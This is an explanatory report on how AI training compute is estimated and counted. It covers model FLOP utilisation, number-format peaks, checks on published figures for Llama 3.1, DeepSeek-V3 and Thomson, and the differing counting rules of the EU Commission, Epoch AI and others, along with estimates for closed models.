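MFU can be calculated from the model's design and the number of tokens processed per second (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, 2026), so it needs no access to the hardware's internal counters. The same paper distinguishes MFU from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays, which can stay high while MFU drops because a chip can be busy while doing little of the arithmetic that the model needs.

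Two teams can also calculate different MFUs for the same run if they count different operations. *Innata-0* (2026) reports an MFU of 25.3% for one run of a text-to-video model, counting only the operations of the model being trained. The figure is 31.0% with the operations of a second network, which compresses the video beforehand and isn't trained during the run. Both figures leave out recomputation and padding, the filler that brings short inputs up to a standard length.

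The time in the formula can also be measured in different ways. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run language models, uses the duration of a training step for graphics chips. For TPUs, Google's own AI chips, it includes only the time the chips spent on the counted operations. Leaving out idle time raises the result, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

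In reinforcement learning, the chips that update the model may spend much of their time waiting for other chips to write answers. *ThunderSync* (2026) includes this waiting time in its MFU for the updating chips, but leaves out the chips that write the answers and the operations they perform. The percentage is useful for finding delays, but it can't be multiplied by all of a project's chip-hours to estimate total compute, because it doesn't measure the other chips' utilisation.

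### Measured values from 2025 and 2026

Several recent MFU measurements are below the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. *Mecellem Models* (2026), for example, describes further training of two small Qwen3 models on Turkish text, mostly at an MFU of around 20%. The table compares it with others.

| Training run | Chip | Peak used, in 10^12 FLOP/s | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (published 2025) | H800 | 989 | 38.9% or 43.7% |
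| Qwen3-1.7B, Turkish (2026) | H100 | 989 | 20.3 to 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Turkish (2026) | H100 | 989 | 18.7% |
| Innata-0, video (2026) | Rated like an H100 | 989 | 25.3% or 31.0% |
| Beam (2026) | B300 | 2,250 | 21%, or 18% with restarts |

The Turkish figures are medians that leave out time spent saving and testing the model, so the average over all chip-hours was probably a little lower. Beam's low figure may be partly due to its chip, the B300, which can do more than twice as many operations per second as the H100. That makes it harder for memory and communication to keep up. Mixture-of-experts models also require a lot of communication, because tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts.

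Applying Epoch AI's usual range to Beam's chip-hours would give 1.7 to 2.8 times the actual compute. That is within the factor of three Epoch AI allows for its most confident estimates, but the result would always be an overestimate.

Evidence on the long-term trend is limited, because Epoch AI's study of what drives the growth of training compute found utilisation figures for only 22 models. Utilisation rose by about 10% a year across these models, with a plausible range from no growth to 20%, and Epoch AI left the figures out of its main analysis. Developers who have worked hard on efficiency may also be more likely to publish their utilisation, which would make the typical range too high for other developers.

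### Checking Llama 3.1 405B

Meta gives about 30.8 million H100-hours for training Llama 3.1 405B. That is equivalent to 78 days on 16,384 chips. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers as 989.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and *Mecellem Models* gives 989 × 10^12 for the SXM version, which large servers use. At that speed:

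30.8 million × 3,600 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

At peak throughput, the chips would have performed nearly three times the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reports and that 6ND gives. The implied utilisation is about 35%, below the MFU of 38 to 43% that Meta reports for the different stages of pretraining.

Lost time probably explains most of the gap. Meta's MFU measures how fast the chips ran in a given configuration, while the chip-hours are likely to include interruptions. In the main configuration, each of the 16,384 chips performed 400 × 10^12 useful operations per second. At that rate, 30.8 million chip-hours would produce 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 17% more than the count. If interruptions took up a tenth of those hours, the total would be 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

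The rest of the gap may come from attention, which 6ND leaves out. At the text length Meta used for most of the training, attention adds about 4%, raising the count to 3.9 × 10^25. The two figures then differ by less than 2%, but some of that agreement must be luck. Meta says only that useful training took up more than 90% of the time, so the lost time could have been less than assumed. The hours may also include some work after pretraining.

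Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30 to 50% utilisation would have estimated 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure is towards the bottom of that range.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining. The H800 has slower links and less capacity for 64-bit arithmetic than the H100, but it appears to be as fast at lower precision. Zhao and colleagues report 432 × 10^12 operations per second at 43.73% utilisation, which implies a peak of about 988 × 10^12. At a peak of 989 × 10^12, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the reported hours. The 6ND estimate is 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP, so the implied utilisation is again about 35%.

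Here too, the developer's own figures are higher, at 38.9% and 43.7%, but lost time can't explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 chips. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the reported total. Either the run lost hardly any time or DeepSeek left the lost time out of its total.

The difference comes from the operations that each figure counts:

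| Operations counted | Per token | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only, as in 6ND | 222 billion | 35% |
| With attention to earlier tokens | 250 billion | 38.9% |
| With attention to all tokens, including irrelevant ones | 280 billion | 43.7% |

All three percentages describe the same chips doing the same work in the same time. Multiplying a published MFU by chip-hours gives a compute total that follows the counting rule used for that MFU. For DeepSeek-V3, the highest total under these rules is a quarter larger than the lowest.

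Chip-hours can also expose a mistaken operation count. Using all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in 6ND, instead of only the active ones, gives 5.96 × 10^25 FLOP. At their 16-bit peak, DeepSeek's chips could have performed only 9.5 × 10^24 operations during the run, so the count would imply an impossible utilisation of over 600%. A reader can detect this error without knowing that DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model.

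### The peak depends on the number format

DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits rather than the 16 used by BF16, a more common training format. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16, so it has at least two peak speeds. Advertised speeds are often double these peaks because they assume sparsity, in which the chip skips half of the multiplications when half of the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. The dense rating, which excludes this shortcut, is the right one for training.

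The table applies three ratings to DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million hours. The FP8 values are for the H100 and assume that the H800 matches it in FP8, as it does in BF16.

| Rating | Peak, in FLOP/s | Total at peak | Utilisation implied by 6ND | Estimate at an assumed 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 0.99 × 10^15 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 35% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| FP8, dense | 1.98 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 17% | 6.6 × 10^24 |
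| FP8, sparse | 3.96 × 10^15 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9% | 1.3 × 10^25 |

An outsider who knows the chip and the hours and assumes a sensible utilisation could still misestimate the training compute by a factor of four. The highest estimate would put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

It isn't obvious which dense rating is fair for DeepSeek-V3. The model was trained in mixed precision, with some steps in FP8 and others in longer formats, so the real ceiling lay between the BF16 and FP8 peaks. Zhao and colleagues use the BF16 peak, which makes their MFU comparable with Meta's but hides how much of the chips' FP8 capacity went unused. *CCL-Bench 1.0* also uses the BF16 peak for every chip it measures. Under this convention, a run that uses FP8 very efficiently could in principle have an MFU above 100%.

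The choice of format also affects predictions of training time. Clark's estimate that 10^26 FLOP would take 34.7 million H100-hours assumes 40% of a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the FP8 rating. Meta trained in BF16 and performed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 30.8 million hours. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 81 million hours.

For older models, the estimate usually depends on whether training used 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. Among the chips in 35 publications that Epoch AI examined, the average peak in 2021 was 65 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 366 × 10^12 for 16-bit, more than five times as high. Many papers don't name the format. Epoch AI suggests assuming 32 bits for work from before 2019 and 16 bits for large models from companies, which have engineers to handle the switch. When its staff asked a few PhD students, most said they hadn't tried to optimise their runs.

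A wrong guess about the number format can easily cause a larger error than a wrong guess about utilisation. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers didn't report the format. Epoch AI says this could change the result by a factor of four, so it rates the estimate "likely", meaning probably within a factor of ten. It still rates an estimate "confident" if the only unknown is a utilisation between 30% and 50%.

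### Why a FLOP counts the same in every format

Epoch AI's database does not adjust for number format, so an FP8 multiplication and a 32-bit one each count as one FLOP. It also counts the operations of some older models that used integers instead of floating-point numbers.

There are strong practical reasons to count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The count then depends only on the model's design and the amount of data, which makes the 6ND estimate possible. There is also no agreed way to convert between formats. Based on chip speed, a BF16 operation would be worth two FP8 operations, but if a model learns equally well in FP8, the two are worth the same. A correction would also require knowing the format of every run. Epoch AI uses a language model to classify formats from published documents, and in a test on 192 models the classifications were wrong 4% of the time.

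But the rule hides changes in how much chip time an operation takes. A developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 can perform up to twice as many operations with the same chips in the same time, so a model's training compute could double without any increase in hardware or spending. DeepSeek describes its model as the first to show that FP8 training works at an extremely large scale, so this matters most when comparing models from before and after late 2024. Earlier moves from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers had a similar effect.

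Totals of computing capacity, including those for whole countries, are often sums of chips' peak speeds. These sums make sense only if all the speeds are rated for the same number format.

### Thomson and an 85% utilisation

*Thomson*, a 2026 report from the information company Thomson Reuters, shows how much a compute estimate depends on the meaning of "utilisation". Chen, Parker and colleagues built the model it describes by training Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, on legal, tax and news material. They estimated its training compute with the chip-time formula, following the European Union's guidelines. All stages ran on Nvidia's B200, for which they give a dense BF16 peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

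They used a different utilisation for each stage of the project. The table combines some of these stages and also shows the result of assuming 30% utilisation throughout.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Utilisation | FLOP | FLOP at a flat 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 36,300 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 | 8.8 × 10^22 |
| Learning from preferred answers | 1,000 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
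| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 15,400 | 35% | 4.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 35,100 | 56% | 1.6 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^22 |
| Total | 87,800 | 65% on average | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^23 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the stage-by-stage total is about 2.2 times the flat-rate total. Most of the increase comes from continued pretraining. They measured the percentages on a smaller version of the model and applied them to the large one. The reinforcement learning measurements varied widely, with margins of 16.5 percentage points around the 35% and 19.3 around the 56%.

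Separate percentages for each stage are a good idea in principle, since pretraining and reinforcement learning use chips very differently. But an MFU of 85% would be about twice what Meta and DeepSeek achieved, and above the 75% that Epoch AI considers very unlikely even for a single chip.

A count of operations suggests that it isn't an MFU at all. The base model has 17 billion active parameters, and the budget for continued pretraining was 200 billion tokens. Hence:

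6 × (17 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) ≈ 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about a twelfth of the figure in the table. If the run went through its token budget once, the MFU for this stage was around 7%. Counting all 397 billion parameters doesn't explain the 85% either, because it gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the 2.9 × 10^23 that the chips could have performed at peak. Chen and colleagues give the 6ND formula as an independent check but don't report the result of applying it.

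The 85% most likely measures how busy the chips were, like the "GPU utilization" in monitoring software. If so, the more detailed method made the estimate for this stage less accurate, because the flat 30% was already more than four times too high.

The error has no legal consequence for Thomson, because even at 100% utilisation the total would be 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But using 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP for continued pretraining halves the total, from 4.6 × 10^23 to 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and it would fall further if the percentages for the other stages have the same problem.

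## Which work counts as training compute

When Chen and colleagues estimated Thomson's training compute, they counted only their own work and left out the training of the Qwen model they started from. In Epoch AI's database, the main total covers pretraining, including that of a reused base model, and a separate column lists fine-tuning. Most or all of Chen and colleagues' work would go in that column, so their total and Epoch's main total might include none of the same operations, even if both were measured perfectly.

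The choice of what to count mattered less for older models. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely more on other models' outputs, on reward models and on long post-training. These can all use a lot of compute, which often isn't counted.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, knew of only two public sets of guidelines on what to count: a draft by the European Commission and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by major technology companies.

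### The European Commission's two definitions

The European Commission's final rules are in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). They explain how a provider, a company that puts a model on the market, should check whether the model crosses a compute threshold. The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can amend or withdraw them as the technology changes.

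The annex defines training compute in two ways, which can give different totals for the same model. For the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the Commission counts the cumulative amount, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This follows an explanatory passage in the Act that gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. For models below the threshold, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

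### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The Commission and Epoch AI both count pretraining. The Commission also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning because both update the parameters. Epoch AI excludes fine-tuning from its main total. It classifies work as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way or if the work clearly uses a pretrained model in a distinct phase. The developer's wording can therefore affect whether Epoch AI's main total includes the same work.

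The amount of compute that post-training adds varies by model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, estimated that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the pretraining compute. It put the post-training share at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step.

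In reinforcement learning, the total also depends on whether it includes the compute the model uses to produce its own training examples. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing Go against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so leaving out the search would remove more than 99% of the total.

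Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games. They include any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, and any that creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The games meet the second condition because they reflect how well the system played at the time and would be much less useful for training a different system.

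Safety training is more disputed. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules don't discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but counts safety training that updates the model's parameters.

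### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. The Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples the developer threw away. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

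Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data, public or private, because developers can reuse the data to train other models. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

A related technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, but it does count the compute used to generate private data with it. This is apparently a change, because Casper and colleagues describe the earlier draft as including teacher models.

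If a student model's training compute excludes the compute used to train its teacher, a developer could put most of its compute into the teacher and very little into the student it releases. This omission has been called the "distillation loophole". For example, DeepSeek-V3 learned in part from DeepSeek-R1, but the widely quoted training budget of $6 million for V3 doesn't include the cost of training R1.

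Counting the teacher's training compute is also a problem, because one teacher can have many students, and adding the full amount to each would count the same operations several times. Dividing it among the students would require measuring how much each learned from the teacher, which Erben and colleagues consider exceptionally difficult even with every detail of the training known. They would count only the teacher's forward passes if its parameters stay fixed, and the training of both models if the two train each other.

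### Reused and combined models

The Commission and Epoch AI count the compute used to make a reused base model. Casper and colleagues would leave it out if the model was free and openly available, partly because records of how such models were made are often poor. They suggest still counting it if the same developer recently released the base model, because a developer could otherwise publish a half-finished model, continue training it and count only the later training.

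Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined parameters, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the highest figure for any one of the ten models, 10^25 FLOP, because joining existing models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could exploit this method by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

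If a developer combines models and then trains the result further as a whole, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* counts all the training compute in one total. It counts each model's compute separately if the models only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter.

### Abandoned runs, experiments and recomputation

The Frontier Model Forum excludes compute spent on discarded versions of a model because nothing from them goes explicitly into the final one. Erben and colleagues agree. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute for research into better training methods. That seems to exclude an abandoned run, unless the developer keeps some of its parameters for the final model.

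Casper and colleagues object that leaving out discarded versions lets developers hide a large part of a project. They would also count recomputation, which the Commission and the Forum exclude. They are less sure about counting general research that may help many future models. They recommend itemised reports in which developers justify whatever they leave out.

| Work | European Commission, for 10^25 FLOP | Epoch AI, main total | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
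|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning | Included | Separate column | No specific rule | Included, unless only for safety |
| Reinforcement learning | Included | Separate column if a distinct phase | No specific rule | Included, unless only for safety |
| Writing private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | No specific rule | No specific rule | Included |
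| Training a teacher | Excluded | No specific rule | No specific rule | Included, unless free and open |
| Reused base model | Included | Included | Included if trained further as a whole | Included, unless free and open |
| Abandoned runs | Excluded if they yield only lessons | No specific rule | Excluded | Included |
| General research experiments | Excluded if they yield only lessons | No specific rule | No specific rule | Unclear |
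| Recomputation | Excluded | No specific rule | Excluded | Included |

### One model, two totals

An invented example shows how much the counting rules can matter. A company trains a model with 80 billion parameters, all active, on 15 trillion tokens. One trillion of these are synthetic, kept from four trillion that the company's private 400-billion-parameter teacher model generated. After pretraining, the company fine-tunes the model on 50 billion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates one trillion tokens and trains on all of them. Generation and training together take eight operations per parameter for each token. The company had also abandoned an earlier attempt after four trillion tokens.

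| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Epoch AI, main total | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 80 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 80 billion × 50 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 80 billion × 1 trillion | 6.4 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 4 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
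| Training the teacher | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Abandoned attempt | 6 × 80 billion × 4 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| **Total** | | | **7.2 × 10^24** | **1.1 × 10^25** |

The model's training compute is about 83,000 petaflop/s-days by Epoch AI's convention, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 128,000 by the Commission's, which is above it. Epoch AI has no specific rule for synthetic data, so the table leaves it out of Epoch AI's total. Casper and colleagues' rules would give about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly from the teacher model.

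The Commission's result depends on details that don't affect the model's capabilities. If the Commission counted only the synthetic tokens that the company kept, the total would be 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. If the company published all four trillion tokens, the compute used to generate them would not count, and the total would be 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Methods and the 30% margin

The Commission lets providers use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions. In the invented example, if a provider reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. But the choice of rule matters more than the margin here, because Epoch AI's total plus 30% is 9.4 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.

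The annex describes two methods. The hardware-based method uses the chip-time formula, and the architecture-based method counts operations, with 6ND as a shortcut for some large dense language models. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, as do Epoch AI and the Frontier Model Forum.

The two methods can give estimates for the same model that differ by more than the margin. Erben and colleagues compared the methods across 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They wanted providers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 1.18 times the lower estimate when the two differ by a factor of 1.4. A provider with its own measurements should be able to estimate compute more accurately than an outsider, but the Commission doesn't require providers to check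 one method against the other.

The annex's hardware formula uses the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it, so a provider could easily enter the figure from monitoring software by mistake, instead of the model FLOP utilisation. This may be how Chen and colleagues, who followed these guidelines, arrived at 85% utilisation for one stage of Thomson's training.

The Commission's test for when 6ND is safe to use, given in a footnote, also appears to be wrong. Under this test, a dense model is large enough if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For texts of 131,072 tokens, that is about 11,000 parameters, so practically every language model passes. Judging by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the Commission should have used the model's width instead of its parameter count. Llama 3.1 405B passes the test as written, even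 though attention adds 67% to its operations at that length.

One of the Commission's examples shows how much the assumed utilisation can change an estimate. To justify its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each, at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One of them, an image model, trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. Its estimated compute is just over 10^23 FLOP at an assumed 50% utilisation, but at 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range, it would fall below the threshold, to about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

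The other proposals allow smaller omissions. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring embeddings. Erben and colleagues would not require detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks about them. A 20% cutoff could leave out nearly all the post-training of many models.

### OpenAI's compute spending in 2024

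Most of these rules can exclude far more compute than they count. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's reported 2024 spending on compute with the estimated cost of its final training runs, the runs that directly produced the models it released.

The spending figures come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. They put training compute at $3 billion and inference, the running of finished models, at $1.8 billion. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Because it didn't know how OpenAI separated research from training, it combined the two into $5 billion for research and development.

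Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. The window extends into 2025 because companies release models some time after training them. The largest was GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used to train it than about the number of operations. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million.

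For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the operations first and converted them to dollars. Its estimates were 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for the video model Sora Turbo. It assumed 40% utilisation of an H100's BF16 peak and a price of $2 per chip-hour, and the resulting midpoints for all these models add up to about $55 million.

| Use of compute | Cost in 2024 | Kind of figure |
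|---|---|---|
| Inference | $1.8 billion | Reported by the press |
| Research and development | $5 billion | Reported, with Epoch AI's adjustment for research |
| Final training runs, part of the above | About $0.45 billion | Calculated from the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges |

The final runs therefore used about 9% of the research and development compute, or 7% of all the compute in the table. Even if every estimate were at the upper end of its range, they would account for only about 30% of research and development compute. The rest went to other work, including experiments, preparatory runs and models that OpenAI didn't release.

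OpenAI showed investors the documents in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The models in Epoch AI's window may not match the year's spending exactly, and the inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. These weaknesses probably don't change the main finding, because even the highest estimate for the final runs accounts for less than half of the $5 billion. A model's training compute is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its developer needed to create it.

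The split may have changed since then. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

### Anthropic's compute shares in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes some of the company's own figures and presents compute allocation as one of three ways to follow AI development inside a company. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

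From 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and research led by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Neither figure shows how much compute went to final training runs, so they can't be compared with the breakdown for OpenAI. A single week may also be unusual, especially if a large run starts or ends in it. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported, so the 6% doesn't measure Anthropic's overall effort on safety.

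Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check such figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that all frontier companies should regularly report how they divide their compute, for example between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and have auditors verify the reports.

Reports that cover a whole company's compute instead of a single model's also need accounting rules. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that would limit the compute companies spend on making AI more capable. Excluding experiments would defeat the purpose of such a limit. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress, and they suggest dropping their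 exemption for narrow safety work if it proves too hard to judge.

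## Estimates for models whose makers disclose nothing

Only someone with a model's training records can use the counting rules. In 2020, OpenAI published a table of GPT-3's parameters, tokens and total operations. But according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, developers no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of the largest recent models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders have to infer the compute of such models from chips, prices or test scores. They can rarely check their estimates, but in December 2026 an Anthropic co-founder gave enough information to test some of them.

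### What developers still publish

Many leading companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Meta's earlier Llama 3 paper gives both operation counts and chip-hours. With less disclosure, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth, because the biggest models are missing from the data.

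Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for training compute figures for 62 AI systems released up to August 2026. He found figures for all 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but for only eight of the 27 closed models, none of them released in 2026. His main sources, Epoch AI and Our World in Data, include outside estimates, so most of the closed models lacked even a published guess. He chose the systems partly for the records they had, so these shares don't describe all AI models. He also warns against treating the gaps as random, since they depend on the developer, the date and the kind of release.

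Training compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models because an outsider can count the parameters and needs only the number of training tokens. Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 open releases against 24 disclosure criteria in *What Carries Forward?*. Developers gave the size of the training data for 37 of them, which is usually enough for a 6ND estimate if they also say how many times the model went through the data. Only two releases met the criterion for the compute of the final training run. For some of the others, developers gave chip-hours or a compute budget but too little detail about the method or the training stage to meet it.

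Open developers also disclose less than they used to. DeepSeek's score in this audit fell from 6 to 3 out of 24 over six releases. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, Islam and Zaman counted six gains and ten losses on the compute criteria. Even OLMo 3, whose developer publishes training code and data, lost the credit that OLMo 2 had earned for final training compute, though it gained one for describing the hardware.

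A 2025 list by Epoch AI contains 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI rates nine of the estimates "high-precision". Published parameter and token counts were enough for Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and a few others. For xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3, Epoch AI used the training time, the hardware and statements by the company and Elon Musk. Every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has a lower rating, and eight entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

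*Please Report Your Compute*, an Epoch AI opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, calls on researchers and engineers to report their compute consistently. It explains that the figures would help separate progress due to scale from progress due to new algorithms, help forecasters anticipate new abilities, and give regulators and companies something measurable to build rules on. Epoch AI offered an online calculator to make reporting easier, but the leading companies withhold their figures because of competition, not because the calculation is difficult.

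### Chips, dates and prices

The chip-time formula still works if someone can guess its inputs. Suppose a company reportedly has a cluster of 50,000 H100s, and the release dates of its models allow a training run of 60 to 120 days. At 40% of the BF16 peak, the run would have used 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Training in FP8 at the same utilisation would double both figures, and giving half the cluster to other work would halve them.

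Epoch AI used roughly this method to estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, relying on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. A looser method starts from a company's total compute supply. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculating on this basis that Anthropic's Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. This method requires guessing what share of the supply went into one run. OpenAI's final training runs used only about 9% of its research and development compute in 2024.

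Training costs are another clue. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. Willison reproduced the remark on his blog. If the cost was $40 million and an H100-hour cost $4, Anthropic bought 10 million hours, which yield 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% of the BF16 peak. If the cost was $80 million and an H100-hour cost $2, it bought 40 million hours, which yield 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% of the FP8 peak. The remark about 10^26 rules out the top of this range. Epoch AI settled on 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 and recorded 3.4 × 10^25, close to the geometric midpoint.

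The price of using a model gives a rough idea of its size, because each token takes about two operations per active parameter. If a developer charges $4 per million tokens and keeps half as profit, the remaining $2 pays for one H100-hour. At 40% of the BF16 peak, that hour provides 1.4 × 10^12 operations per token, which suggests about 710 billion active parameters. At 20% utilisation, the estimate is half as large.

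Speed is a similar hint, because chips have to read the active parameters from memory to write each new token, which makes a bigger model slower on the same hardware. But developers can also accept slower output to cut costs by serving more users at once, so speed alone isn't enough to determine a model's size.

To get from size to training compute, the outsider must also assume how many tokens the developer used per active parameter. If that ratio is r, then D = rN, and the 6ND rule becomes:

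C ≈ 6rN²

Because N is squared, an estimate of size that is twice too high makes the compute four times too high.

Estimates for closed models also depend on one another, so an error in one affects those based on it. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI took 40% of its own GPT-4 estimate and got 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It then raised the figure to 10^25 FLOP, the amount the developer had reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed that model. For Claude Sonnet 4, Epoch AI reasoned that Anthropic may have scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute is also an estimate. It placed Claude Opus 4's compute above that of 3.5 Sonnet and perhaps level with that of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

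### Reading compute off benchmark scores

When even the chips and costs are unknown, Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI calls this imputation. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a high score suggests a large training run.

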